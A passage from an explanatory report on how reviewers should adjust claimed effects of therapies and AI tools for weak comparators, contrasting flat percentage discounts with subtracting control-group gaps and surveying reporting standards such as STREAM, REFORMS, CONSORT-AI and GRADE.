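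A flat discount, such as halving every claimed effect, would save a lot of work, but the evidence for it is weaker than it first appears. Effects roughly halved in the 2018 depression analysis, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites evidence that when researchers repeat studies in the social and behavioural sciences, they typically find effects less than half the original size. But the shrinkage in repeated studies has many causes, including luck and selective publication, and can occur even when the comparator was ideal.

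A fixed percentage discount also fails within a single field. If usual care is 0.29 better than waiting, subtracting 0.29 removes a larger share of a small waitlist result than of a large one.

| Effect against waitlist | Effect against usual care | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.66 | 31% |
| 0.80 | 0.51 | 36% |
| 0.40 | 0.11 | 73% |
| 0.29 | 0.00 | 100% |

Subtracting the gap between control groups takes the largest proportion off modest effects, which are common for apps without human support. A reviewer who noticed that therapy's effect is about a third smaller in usual-care trials than in waitlist trials, and took a third off a waitlist result of 0.40, would get 0.27, just above the threshold for a worthwhile benefit. Subtracting the gap of 0.29 instead gives 0.11, well below the threshold. Subtraction is the better default because it follows from the definition of the effect,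 whereas taking off a percentage assumes that the gap between the two control groups shrinks when the treatment is weaker.

The estimated effects of different therapies also shrank by different amounts when Cuijpers and colleagues applied the same three corrections in 2018. The effect of supportive counselling fell from 0.58 to 0.35 (40%), and that of problem-solving therapy from 0.77 to 0.20 (74%). Few trials were left after the corrections, so these percentages are unreliable.

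The effect of changing the baseline varies far more across AI research. In the cases described earlier, a more demanding comparator left Kai's advantage on anxiety unchanged, cut a language model's diagnostic lead by about 40%, reduced one neural network's speed advantage from 1,000-fold to 7-fold, and turned GPT-5.5's lead over a standard library into a deficit. Halving these claims would have discounted the first too much and the last two far too little. Halving would also adjust a claim in the wrong direction if the comparator was too strong, as when an app is tested against a workbook with the same exercises.

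### What existing standards ask about comparators

Reviewers can make these adjustments only if authors describe what they compared. Several standards cover this for different kinds of study. CONSORT-AI extends the main reporting checklist for randomised trials to medical AI. Guideline panels use GRADE to rate how certain they are about a body of evidence.

| Standard | Kind of evidence | What it covers about the comparator |
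|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Tests of AI models for dangerous chemical and biological abilities | Who the human test-takers were and how they worked, or why there were none and what replaces them |
| REFORMS | Scientific studies that rely on machine learning | Why the baselines are appropriate |
| CONSORT-AI | Randomised trials of medical AI | What each group received, through the general CONSORT checklist |
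| GRADE | Bodies of evidence behind a recommendation | Whether the comparator in the studies matches the one in the question |

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), developed in consultation with 23 experts, has the most detailed requirements for human baselines. A report must state how many people took part, their qualifications and scores, how long they had and what resources they could use. For full credit, it must also describe recruitment, motivation, statistical uncertainty and any important differences between the human and AI tests.

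The invented examples in STREAM show why a reviewer needs all this information. Fifteen experts average 62%. A model averages 47.3% under standard conditions, but 63.7% with extra software, more time and the best of five answers. A reviewer who saw only the first score would place the model well below the experts, while one who saw only the second would place it about level with them. A weak human baseline would exaggerate the model's danger, as in uplift trials.

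If a developer has no human baseline, it must explain why and offer another way to interpret the score. A smaller company may show that its model scores below a more capable one. McCaslin and colleagues warn that such comparisons can produce a "ratcheting" effect, in which increasingly strong comparison models obscure a worrying level of ability. The baseline for marginal risk moves in the same way. They suggest asking experts to agree on what score would be concerning, which gives a reference point that does not rise with each release.

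In one of the 32 items in *REFORMS*, Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023) ask authors to justify that they compared their model with appropriate baselines. The guidance adds that authors need to say how they trained and optimised those baselines. This item would expose many of the untuned baselines in machine-learning papers. But authors and referees decide what counts as "appropriate", so a team that sincerely believes its baseline is appropriate can satisfy the item without trying a simple method.

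CONSORT-AI adds 14 items to the general checklist. The guidelines for AI evaluation trials summarise them as covering matters such as the algorithm's version, its training data and how people interact with it. They make the AI arm easier to reproduce but do little for the control arm, which authors describe under the general checklist. The guidelines are stricter than CONSORT-AI and call for researchers to name the comparison condition in the title and justify choosing no tool, a placebo interface, an alternative tool or standard practice. Adding "compared with a waitlist" to a title would prevent a good deal of confusion, since many people read only the title.

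These three are mainly reporting standards, so a study can comply with them and still use a comparator that doesn't fit the reader's decision. McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the underlying tests.

Under GRADE, evidence from randomised trials starts with a high certainty rating, which reviewers can lower for several reasons, including "indirectness". This covers differences between the studies and the reviewers' question in patients, treatments, comparators or outcomes, as well as reliance on indirect comparisons. If a panel wanted to know how a treatment compares with usual care but found only trials comparing it with a waitlist, it could lower the rating by one or more levels.

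Lowering the certainty rating shows that the panel is less confident but leaves the effect size unchanged, so readers of a summary that reports "0.80, moderate certainty" may remember only the 0.80. Subtracting the expected gap reduces the figure to 0.51 but hides the doubtful assumptions behind it. Reviewers should therefore report the adjusted figure with a lowered rating. This does not count the same problem twice, since the subtraction corrects for the expected gap and the rating reflects doubt about whether that gap applies.

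### Does discounting penalise honest early studies?

New treatments and tools usually start with small trials and easy comparators, for reasons that Freedland's panel defended. A reviewer who marks down every trial with a waitlist control could penalize researchers for starting sensibly, while a large company that can afford a stronger control arm avoids the penalty.

The procedure avoids most of this because it discounts only claims that go beyond the comparison tested. A team that reports "0.80 better than waiting" can keep the 0.80. A team that implies the app would improve on existing care has to use 0.51 instead, unless it rewords the claim.

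Leaving results unadjusted is also unfair to researchers who choose a harder test. Suppose one team finds that its app has an effect of 0.60 against a waitlist, and another finds that its app has an effect of 0.40 against usual care. A funder who ranks the raw figures will choose the first app. But the first app's estimated effect against usual care is 0.31, so the second is probably better.

The objection has more force when reviewers treat missing details as proof of a bad study. Cuijpers and colleagues point out in the 2018 paper that trials they rated at risk of bias were not necessarily of low quality, because for a long time researchers did not usually describe exactly how they randomised people, even if they did it properly. Early AI evaluations have the same problem, because many came out before there was any standard for what to record. A reviewer should mark such details as unknown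 and ask the authors, who often still have them.

A wide interval can also do harm if a funder reads it as failure. An estimate of 0.51 (0.13 to 0.89) is a good reason to pay for a trial against usual care. That trial would need about 60 people per arm if the estimate is right, or about 270 to detect an effect as small as 0.24.
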